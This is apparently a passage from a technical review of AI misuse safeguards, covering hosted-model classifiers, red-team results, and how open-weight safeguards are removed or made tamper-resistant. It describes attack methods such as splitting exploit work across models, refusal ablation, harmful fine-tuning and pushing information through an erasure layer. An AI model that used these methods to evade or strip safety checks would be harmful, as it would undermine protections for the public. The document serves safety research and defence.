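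Fable 5's safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to the launch announcement. That figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. It also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, as well as cybersecurity. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges in the January system, because a session can contain many exchanges. But if each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, only about 1% of 20-exchange sessions would contain a flag. If the true figure for Fable 5 was close to 5%, the wider range of topics and the larger margin probably account for most of the difference.

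The safeguards also affected some users more than others. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. This was one person's initial testing, but it suggested that the classifiers were responding to cybersecurity as a whole. Someone in that field could lose access to the stronger model in most sessions, while most other users never noticed the safeguards.

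At first, the restrictions affected biologists most. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In testing, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%, which mostly helped people with health or educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for much professional research.

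Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, reports similar progress in cybersecurity. The new safeguards block significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's, though still more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Against an updated version of the automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The classifier raises fewer false alarms partly because Anthropic decided to allow more. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mainly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often work.

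Outside testers also had little success against Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on tasks that each required a working exploit for a known flaw. It never obtained one from Fable 5.1 alone. It obtained an exploit in four sessions, but only by also using a second, weaker model and dividing the work into requests that mostly looked harmless separately. A safeguard that checks each conversation by itself has little to detect when the work is divided this way. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 with both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful information on two, both from the second group.

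Anthropic says it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim than saying nobody has found a universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak might be rated below critical on the draft scale if it were hard to discover or took a lot of effort to use.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single model with two levels of protection. Organisations can apply for the less restricted version through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

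### What the company gains by running the system

Research suggests that it matters whether attackers can inspect a probe. Probes catch ordinary jailbreaks well. But in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that adaptive attacks could often reduce a harmfulness probe's recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, from 100% to 0%. On a harder task, writing database code, evading the monitor also made the model perform worse.

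Those attackers could use the internals of the model and the probe. A prompt-only attacker learns much less from each attempt, often just whether the system blocked it. Keeping the probe, its threshold and its training data secret forces the attacker to search by trial and error. Such a search can still work, at least for skilled testers, as the UK institute showed when it quickly succeeded with single questions.

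However, users will accept only so much secrecy. At launch, Fable 5 also had hidden restrictions that made it less useful for AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and the company reversed the policy within a day or so. The revised system card instead describes a fallback to an Opus model. A company can keep a probe's workings secret and still tell users when the probe has acted, but attackers also learn from each notice that an attempt has failed.

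Finding a jailbreak by trial and error takes many attempts, so limiting requests and banning accounts makes it harder, unless the attacker can run their own copy of the model. Suppose a search needs 10,000 attempts, half of them trigger a block, and the company closes an account after 20 blocks. Each account then lasts for about 40 attempts, so the attacker needs about 250 accounts. If the company also limits how many requests an account can send per day, the search takes longer and someone has more time to notice it.

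People searching for jailbreaks stand out because classifiers refuse their requests unusually often. When Anthropic counted red-team queries for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it included only users with a refusal rate above 5%, which is 100 times the 0.05% flag rate on ordinary traffic. But a strict rule based on refusals would also catch legitimate security professionals, especially with safeguards as broad as Fable 5's at launch.

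A company has to keep records to find attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability to be kept for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It says it uses the data only for safety and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers therefore give up some privacy in return for better detection.

Retained conversations can also reveal misuse that the blocking classifiers missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, prompting the model to write a brief assessment of the conversation's safety. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful,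 and 94% of those it rated high priority, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may be wrong. The paper also reports that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

Once the company knows of an attack, it can change the classifier for every user without retraining the main model. Anthropic trained its response to the Amazon report in about two weeks. An update can also disrupt attacks the company has never seen. Before the launch of Fable 5, Trajectory Labs had a jailbreak that worked against an earlier version of the safeguards, and it took five days to adapt it to the final version. That is a modest delay for a well-funded attacker, so the benefit depends on how quickly the company finds the adapted jailbreak and updates the classifier again.

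## What is left of an add-on when the attacker runs the model?

Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer avoids the obstacles of a hosted service, where the company can see requests, close accounts and update the classifier. The user also decides which operations the program performs, so they can leave out any module that is separate from the model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such a user can trivially disable safety tools outside the model.

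The module's accuracy doesn't matter if the user's program never runs it. A probe that would catch 99.9% of harmful replies then catches none, just like one that would catch 90%. For this reason, Casper and colleagues leave output filters off their list of research problems specific to open models. They still think such tools can be very valuable to release with a model, presumably because many users will leave them on.

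GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a recent example. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these three protections, only the training necessarily comes with the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because Claude runs on systems where users cannot switch the safeguards off.

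### Ways to get past a module

The simplest way is deletion: the program skips the module. This needs no training and costs the model none of its ability.

A user can also leave the module in place and disable its trigger. Gated add-ons are the most exposed to this. The adapters in *CLEAR* and SafeRI both depend on a risk score, which anyone who controls the program can change. An inspector who checked only that the adapter's file was present would not notice that the trigger had been disabled.

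An attacker can also leave the module's weights and threshold unchanged but alter the model's earlier layers, so that the activations reaching the module no longer resemble those it learned from. Ordinary fine-tuning can do this by accident, making an old probe unreliable.

Finally, an attacker can edit the model's own weights, either by training it further or by changing them directly. This is the main option against an absorbed module. It takes more work than deleting a module and can damage the model's other abilities.

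### Hosts that lose the module by accident

Some people drop a module by accident. Suppose a company downloads a model with a probe and offers it to customers. If the company's software supports only the standard version of that type of model, it may load the weights and ignore the probe. Customers who can only send prompts then reach a model without its probe, and the developer's tests with the probe running don't apply to this service. The company could discover the problem by sending a few requests that the probe should block.

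*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related accident, in which a well-meaning company fine-tunes a model on harmless data, which weakens its refusals, and then publishes the model or offers it as a service that malicious users can reach. An absorbed safeguard is more exposed to fine-tuning, though it is less likely to get lost when software loads the model because it is in the same file as the rest of the model.

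People who redistribute a model can also insert hidden components. *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside* (Linford, 2026) describes a scan of 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five models with malware hidden in their templates.

### A layer that must stay in place

Deletion is so easy that the other methods matter mainly when something rules it out. Sharma and Khattar ruled it out by requiring their attacker to leave the erasing layer unchanged. The layer has the form

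E(z) = Az + c

where z is the incoming activation vector, A is a fixed matrix and c is a fixed vector. Sharma and Khattar mainly used LEACE, a method that chooses A and c to erase one concept from the activations while changing them as little as possible. On the data used to fit the layer, no linear classifier can then predict the concept better than one that always gives the same answer. This guarantee covers the activations that the model produces now. It does not cover those it would produce after someone edited the earlier layers.

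Sharma and Khattar proved that such an attacker can carry the erased information through the layer if the layer transmits at least one direction readable by a linear classifier that the attacker is allowed to place after it.

Suppose a model represents each picture with two numbers. The first is 1 for a bright background and −1 for a dark one, and the second is 2 for a dog and −2 for a cat. The layer keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. A dog and a cat on bright backgrounds, at (1, 2) and (1, −2), both come out as (1, 0). On dark backgrounds, both come out as (−1, 0), so no classifier after the layer can tell dogs from cats.

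Suppose the attacker edits the earlier layers so that they add the second number to the first. The dogs move to (3, 2) and (1, 2), and the cats move to (−1, −2) and (−3, −2). The layer still erases the second number, but the first is now positive for both dogs and negative for both cats.

The added signal has to be larger than the background. If the attacker added only a quarter of the second number, the results would be 1.5 and −0.5 for the dogs and 0.5 and −1.5 for the cats, so no single threshold would separate them.

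In general, the edit and its effect on a classifier are

new activation = x + s × g(x) × u

classifier's score = h · Ax + s × (h · Au) × g(x)

Here g(x) is a score for the erased concept, u is the direction that carries it, s is the strength of the edit, and h is the classifier's weight vector. The attacker sets the classifier's constant to cancel c. In the example, g(x) is the second number, u and h are both (1, 0), and s is 1. If h · Au is not zero, the attacker can choose the sign of u to make h · Au positive, and with a large enough s, the second term determines the answer.

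Sharma and Khattar write the condition as P_H A ≠ 0, where P_H keeps only the part of the layer's output that the allowed classifiers can read. If those classifiers could read only the second output in the example, which is always zero, the edit would achieve nothing. If the attacker can use any linear classifier, the only matrix that blocks the route is A = 0. That layer gives the same output for every picture, so it also destroys all useful information. Shrinking A does not help, because it shrinks both terms of the score equally.

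When g is a weighted sum of the activations, the edit is a rank-1 adapter plus a constant. The attacker therefore needs only a very small version of the update developers use to make models safer.

### The cost of going through the layer

Sharma and Khattar tested the idea on six pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The model described each picture with 512 numbers. With the erasing layer in place and the earlier layers unchanged, a classifier was right 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. A strong enough edit to the earlier layers restored accuracy to its level before the erasure, 87% to 100% depending on the pair.

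They then limited the size of the edit, defined as the average distance it moves an activation vector divided by the average length of those vectors. In the two-number example, the successful edit moves each vector by 2, or 89% of its length. A much smaller edit was enough in the real model. The attacker had eight labelled pictures to learn the concept from and 2,000 unlabelled ones to adjust the strength. The table shows how much of the attacker's advantage over guessing remained after the layer was applied, with five runs for each pair.

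| Average edit | Advantage over guessing recovered | Runs that recovered at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 0 of 30 |
| 2.5% | 52% | 3 of 30 |
| 10% | 91% | 20 of 30 |

At the 10% edit, accuracy averaged 79.8%, with complete recovery for birds and deer but only 78% recovery for automobiles and trucks. The 50% edit was the only one at which every run reached 90%.

Keeping edits small would clearly weaken this attack, but a developer cannot enforce a limit on a model that other people run. Ordinary tests might not detect the edit either. The attacker can choose a direction that leaves the scores of an existing classifier for the other eight CIFAR-10 classes unchanged, apart from rounding. Two other classifiers, which the attacker had not accounted for, lost only 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points of accuracy at the 10% edit.

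Ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't use the theorem, also got around the layer. After ten training steps, accuracy on the erased classes was 91.7%, compared with 91.5% in a model without the layer, so the layer caused no measurable delay. Fine-tuning was cruder, though, because it used 4,000 labelled pictures and eventually reduced accuracy on the other eight classes from about 84% to 39%.

A weak test can also make the erasure look more complete than it is. Sharma and Khattar trained a linear classifier gradually, in the usual way, and it scored about 51% on the erased activations. The best linear classifier, calculated exactly, scored 83% to 96% on the same activations because rounding errors had left a faint trace of the concept. The trace was usable at only one of the five levels of numerical precision they tried.

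The theorem does not cover layers that are nonlinear, add random noise or clip large values. Such layers might block the route, but Sharma and Khattar do not settle whether any of them would. Most add-ons used in language models, including probes with thresholds and gated adapters, are nonlinear, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The experiments tested image classifiers with harmless classes, not language models or image generators. The general lesson probably still applies: a guarantee about a model's present activations does not extend to its activations after someone edits the model.

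### Tampering with safeguards in the weights

A module absorbed into the model's weights has no separate part to skip. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well safeguards in the weights resist other kinds of tampering. Their main test covered 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights published by each defence's inventors. The defences were rerouting; CRL, a contrastive version of rerouting by Simko and colleagues; latent adversarial training; ReFAT, which trains the model while simulating the removal of refusals; and TAR, designed to resist fine-tuning.

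Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its activations while it ran. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful replies without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. This limit excludes settings that make a model agree to everything but leave it useless. Without the limit, the most harmful setting for Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

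Each model's worst result was above 0.74 out of 1 on StrongREJECT. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack was usually fine-tuning that also teaches the model to respond to a jailbreak, which averaged 0.84 across all the models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was almost as effective, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only a LoRA adapter.

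Two of the five defences did somewhat better than the others. TAR lowered the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format explain 8 points of the difference, and wrong answers explain the rest. CRL kept the model's ability and held up best against harmless fine-tuning. Its average harmfulness after that fine-tuning was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. The other three defences, including the original rerouting method, showed no comparable improvement.

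Those five models came from the defences' inventors, who may have chosen settings that suited other tests, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. With four of the seven, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score to between 7% and 9%, yet its harmfulness after attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

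The defences worked better against a weaker attack, which allowed at most 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster specifically against this attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. A full-strength attack still raised the harmfulness of every defended model in this comparison to at least 0.82. So an absorbed defence may help a company whose training data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, and it may hinder an attacker who makes little effort, but the results give little reason to expect more from it.

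In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no harder to tamper with. Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter model under the same kind of attack. All of these tests used models that can produce harmful answers but were trained to refuse. They do not cover models whose developers removed the dangerous knowledge from the training data.

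### What the attacker gains

Removing a safeguard is worth more to an attacker if the model knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's usable dangerous ability as

accuracy on dangerous subjects × share of harmful requests answered

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the increase in a model's estimated dangerous capability when its safeguards are removed. The estimate is the share of questions on a dangerous subject that the model answers correctly, multiplied by the share of harmful requests it complies with. Suppose removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95%. For a large model that answers 70% of the questions correctly, the estimate rises from 0.035 to 0.665. For a small model that answers 30% correctly, it rises from 0.015 to 0.285. The researchers found that the gap widened with size in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, in models with 0.5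 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The estimate is crude because its accuracy figure comes from harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects, which may be easier than giving someone instructions that work. But it captures a problem with any safeguard that suppresses answers and leaves the knowledge intact. As models improve, such a safeguard hides more knowledge, so an attacker who removes it gains more.

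### Removing refusals without training

An attacker can remove most refusals without fine-tuning by suppressing the refusal direction in the model's activations. Researchers call this refusal ablation, and hobbyists call it abliteration. A program can do it each time the model runs, or someone can edit the weights once so that no special software is needed. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the weight edit took less computation than fine-tuning and did less damage to the quality of ordinary answers.

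*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance. The paper tests three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had safety built into its pretraining, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a safeguard meant to ruin the model if someone tampers with it. It used two kinds of attack that involve no training: refusal ablation, and a malicious system prompt combined with a supplied opening for the reply. Both substantially increased the rate of harmful replies, even when safeguards had been built to resist fine-tuning.

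An earlier study was more encouraging about safety pretraining, in which developers change the text a model first learns from instead of correcting the finished model. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Some had learned only from text that a classifier rated safe. Others had also learned from unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones, tags marking harmful text, examples of refusals, or all of these. The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after ablation.

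The version with all the ingredients held up best and still refused most harmful prompts after the edit. Adding tags to the rewritten text also kept the drop in refusals small. The version with only safe and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other before the edit, so it would have ranked first in a test of the intact models, but it lost many of those refusals afterwards.

Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the pattern to how widely training spreads safety signals. If a model learns mainly one style of refusal, a single direction may control that refusal. If it also learns to recognise and reframe harmful material, removing one direction should leave more of its safety behaviour intact. They conclude that training on refusals alone is especially fragile, but none of their six versions had refusals as its only safety training, and adding refusals to the rewritten text reduced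 the effect of ablation.

The attack in this study was also mild. The researchers applied the same standard edit to every model and did not adapt it to the ones that resisted. The edit had no effect on Qwen-3, and it reduced refusals more in Llama-3.3 than in the other widely used models in the study. The judgments of the main judge, ChatGPT-5, closely matched those of human reviewers, but it recorded only whether a reply was a refusal, so a useless answer counted the same as a harmful one. These differences may explain why *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found a safety-pretrained model of the same size to be brittle, although that paper also used system prompts and supplied openings.

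### Modified models in circulation

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, and that the main concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But a user doesn't need that skill if someone else has already removed the safeguards and published the modified model.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) contains the most detailed count of such models. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and used GPT-5 to sort the candidates. They found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models and 8,164 were compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. The rest were either blends of several models or collections of harmful training data. Counting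 repositories therefore overstates the number of distinct models.

Removing refusals has also become easier. An automated tool released in late 2025 does it with a single command. People published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Over half of the new ones in early 2026 were made with this tool.

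These models are hard to withdraw because deleting the original repository leaves the copies in place. On average, other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times, often under different accounts or on other sites. The copying is much more concentrated than the original work, since three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A commercial service, Venice.ai, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that rarely refuses requests, and other users then repackaged it 73 times.

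Many people evidently use these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended them, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, as a popular program for running models locally matured and before the automated tool existed. Ease of use may therefore matter more than the number of modified models available.

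Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the online publication Transformer that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. This figure is lower than the earlier total from 10a Labs because the two sources counted differently, so it does not show a decline. The newer figure relies on tags, which uploaders choose, while 10a Labs also used searches and classification, and included datasets.

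Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it does not clearly prohibit a general model that has lost its refusals. In early October, the site removed a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, who said it refused 7.5% of harmful requests, was still there in November. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and kept others.

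People who work on the subject disagree about how much the site should remove. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, says that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine" and does not make its use malicious. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but sees unrestricted mass distribution as different. Taking a model down will not stop someone who has kept a copy or can make a new one, but Bengio and colleagues consider it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

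## Can a safeguard be bound to the model so that it cannot be removed?

A separate safety module is trivial to delete, and in the TamperBench tests, fine-tuning defeated most safeguards merged into a model's weights. Researchers have responded by simulating tampering during training, teaching the model to give misleading answers to anyone who removes its refusals, and leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data. Another option is to keep the weights where users cannot edit them.

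### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as one that suppresses knowledge useful for biological weapons. Training then runs two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the program plays the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful text for 64 steps. In the outer loop, it measures how dangerous the copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The quantity to minimise is

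total loss = λ_TR × danger after the simulated attack + λ_retain × damage to ordinary abilities

where the two λs are constants. The program repeats the outer loop 750 times for weapons knowledge.

Suppose a single weight controls the dangerous knowledge, which becomes usable when the weight falls below 4. A simulated 64-step attack lowers the weight from 10 to 2. The outer loop measures the danger after the attack but adjusts the original weight, raising it above 12 so that the same attack would leave it above 4. An attacker who trains for twice as long would lower it by 16 and still succeed. Real protection can extend somewhat beyond the length of the simulated attack, since most of the test attacks on TAR lasted 500 steps, but this isn't guaranteed.

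The choice of loss mattered a lot. When the outer loop was set to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to produce a sharp rise in the first few steps, after which the loss fell. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded predictions spread over many possible tokens in the attacked copy, which eventually blocked the simulated attack throughout.

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons of mass destruction. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The TAR version scored 28.1%, and averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks. A model treated with RMU, the older forgetting method, averaged 64.9% after the same attacks. However, TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, attacks succeeded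 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary model. The TAR model scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

SEAM, a method from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model. It works on gradients. A gradient lists how strongly, and in which direction, each weight affects a loss, and training moves the weights the opposite way. After a small step of size η that lowers the loss on harmful text,

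change in loss on harmless text ≈ −η × (harmful gradient · harmless gradient)

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1, the harmful gradient is (2, 1) and the harmless one is (1, 1). Their dot product is 3, so the loss on harmless text falls by about 0.3 and the attacker's model stays useful. If the harmless gradient were (−1, −1), the same step would raise that loss by about 0.3. SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. It also makes harmful answers harder to relearn, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process.

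Without an attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Weak attacks with 1,000 harmful examples left the model safe, and the strongest cut its average below 30%, close to guessing on some tests. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if harmfulness rose above 10% while the average stayed above 30%, and no attack in their main test did both. But when the attack used kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained on, the mildest version reached 11.7% harmfulness with an average of 49.7%, which meets their definition of success. An attacker who ruins one copy still has the original download, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

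### How the claims shrank

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran published attacks on TAR and on RepNoise, a defence that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. They tested the models released by the defences' inventors and used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were claimed to resist.

The TAR paper reported that two attacks failed completely and one partly succeeded. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, the best run of each scored over 60% on the biosecurity questions. The original figures fell within the range of outcomes, so they were not wrong, but an attacker can keep the best of several runs. The attacks gave more consistent results with a widely used training program, and a slight change of settings let fine-tuning reliably recover most of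 the knowledge.

Some of this weakness was hard to see because results were averaged across attacks. TAR's main result, in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, was a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of fine-tuning on the same data. Suppose 27 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and one raises its score to 65%. The mean is only 26.4%, even though an attacker who uses the successful attack gets a model that scores 65%.

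The models also still had the harmful knowledge. An early TAR model scored at chance on the standard biosecurity test, but above 45% when researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed this but became too sensitive to ordinary biology questions. Fine-tuning that version only on text it was meant to retain brought back much of the knowledge that training was supposed to have removed. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Training on unrelated text should not teach a model the missing facts, so the models must still have contained them.

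In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried refusal ablation, compliant openings and the two together, none of which needs fine-tuning. Across several small models, ablation succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time against TAR and SEAM. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests.

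| Requests | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, refusal ablation | TAR, no attack | TAR, refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2 | 73 | 5 | 26 |
| AdvBench | 0 | 96 | 4 | 62 |
| HarmBench | 1 | 93 | 29 | 33 |

These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it. With a single version chosen in advance, the attack still succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM, but only 6% against TAR. The results for TAR are also less certain than those for SEAM. Kuo and colleagues report 77% elsewhere for what appears to be the same HarmBench test, and they trained their own TAR models with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. Those models had also lost a lot of ability. The 8-billion-parameter one scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the original model.

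TAR and SEAM were presented only as defenses against fine-tuning, but an attacker will use whichever method is easiest. Kuo and colleagues therefore added simulated refusal ablation to the training. Combined with TAR, this lowered the success rate of ablation from 83% to 67% and that of fine-tuning from 50.4% to 43%. Defenders can thus add protection against one attack at a time, though these gains are modest.

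### Wrong answers instead of refusals

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, August 2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing a model's refusals, and tries to make the resulting answers untrustworthy. It borrows an old idea from computer security, in which defenders plant fake documents for intruders to steal.

The training program simulates refusal ablation and teaches the ablated model to give decoy answers. A decoy has the format and confident tone of a real answer but gets one critical detail wrong, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps. Other losses preserve the unaltered model's refusals and keep its replies to harmless requests close to the originals. In a second stage, the program samples answers from the ablated model and trains it to prefer those that a judge rates as fatally flawed over those that would work. The developer merges the result into the weights,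 so there is no separate decoy module to delete.

A behaviour can stay inactive until an attack removes the model's refusals. Russinovich showed this by training Qwen3-14B to open certain replies with a harmless marker word. After training under simulated attack, the probability of the word rose from 0.55% in the released model to 99.98% once a real attack had removed its refusals. With ordinary training, it fell from 78.31% before the attack to 0.14% after it.

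The main experiments tested eight models on requests about chemical and biological hazards. A flaw counted as fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. The table gives percentages for five of the models after refusal ablation. The last column is the share of prompts for which an attacker could assemble a fully usable procedure by comparing 64 answers.

| Model | Fatally flawed answers, no defence | Fatally flawed answers, Fool's Gold | Usable procedure from 64 answers |
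|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6 | 89.9 | 8.3 |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 85.7 | 25.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 72.6 | No valid measurement |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 | 61.7 | No valid measurement |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0 | 50.8 | 62.5 |

Seven of the eight models met the targets that Russinovich had set in advance. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, where the defence raised fatal flaws only from 13.6% to 20.2%. The other seven differed in how well the defence withstood repeated sampling. With Qwen3.5-27B, comparing several answers often revealed the truth, because the errors varied from one answer to the next while the correct details recurred. Qwen3-14B tended to repeat the same errors, so comparing its answers could lead to a false detail. These figures come from only 24 prompts per model, so 8.3% is two prompts.

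Using GPT-4.1 to judge the answers probably inflated the estimated benefit. An expert in the field agreed with 85.7% of its verdicts that an answer was fatally flawed, but also found fatal flaws in about 40% of the answers it had passed, especially those from undefended models. Correcting for the expert's judgements roughly halves the estimated benefit.

An attacker might notice the deception in several ways. Given enough correctly labelled answers, a linear probe on the attacked Qwen3-14B separated flawed answers from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.969. Developers use such probes to catch harmful output, but they would also help an attacker sort decoys. A classifier that read only the text reached 0.927 in one test but 0.557 in another. An attacker who spots a false answer still has to find the true one, and of 100 critical details that Russinovich checked, 20 never appeared correctly in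 64 attempts.

Outside information weakens the defence more. Qwen3-14B's rate of fatal flaws fell from 83.4% to 29.5% after it was fine-tuned on answers from another company's model that had its refusals removed. Thousands of models without refusals are already in circulation, although they help an attacker only if they can answer accurately on the subject. The defence also fails if an undefended copy of the same model is public, and it does nothing against jailbreaks that use prompts alone, because these don't modify the model.

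For honest users, the released model's performance mostly worsened only slightly. Accuracy on school mathematics never fell by more than two percentage points, and a measure of unhelpfulness on harmless requests rose by up to 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions about laboratory protocols, gpt-oss-20b gave a specific wrong value about 5 percentage points more often than before.

People who unknowingly use a modified copy are worse off, since they may get confident falsehoods. The errors also spread to related subjects that the decoys did not cover. A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. In one audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs could have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Russinovich has not released any defended model and says a release would need a notice warning users about modified copies. The notice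 would also alert attackers, although the tests already included some attackers who knew about the defence.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Fine-tuning cannot bring back something the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. A program searched every document for terms from a list. The strictest version of the filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In a lighter version, a small language model reviewed some of those documents so that harmless biology could stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

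The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. An attacker therefore has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

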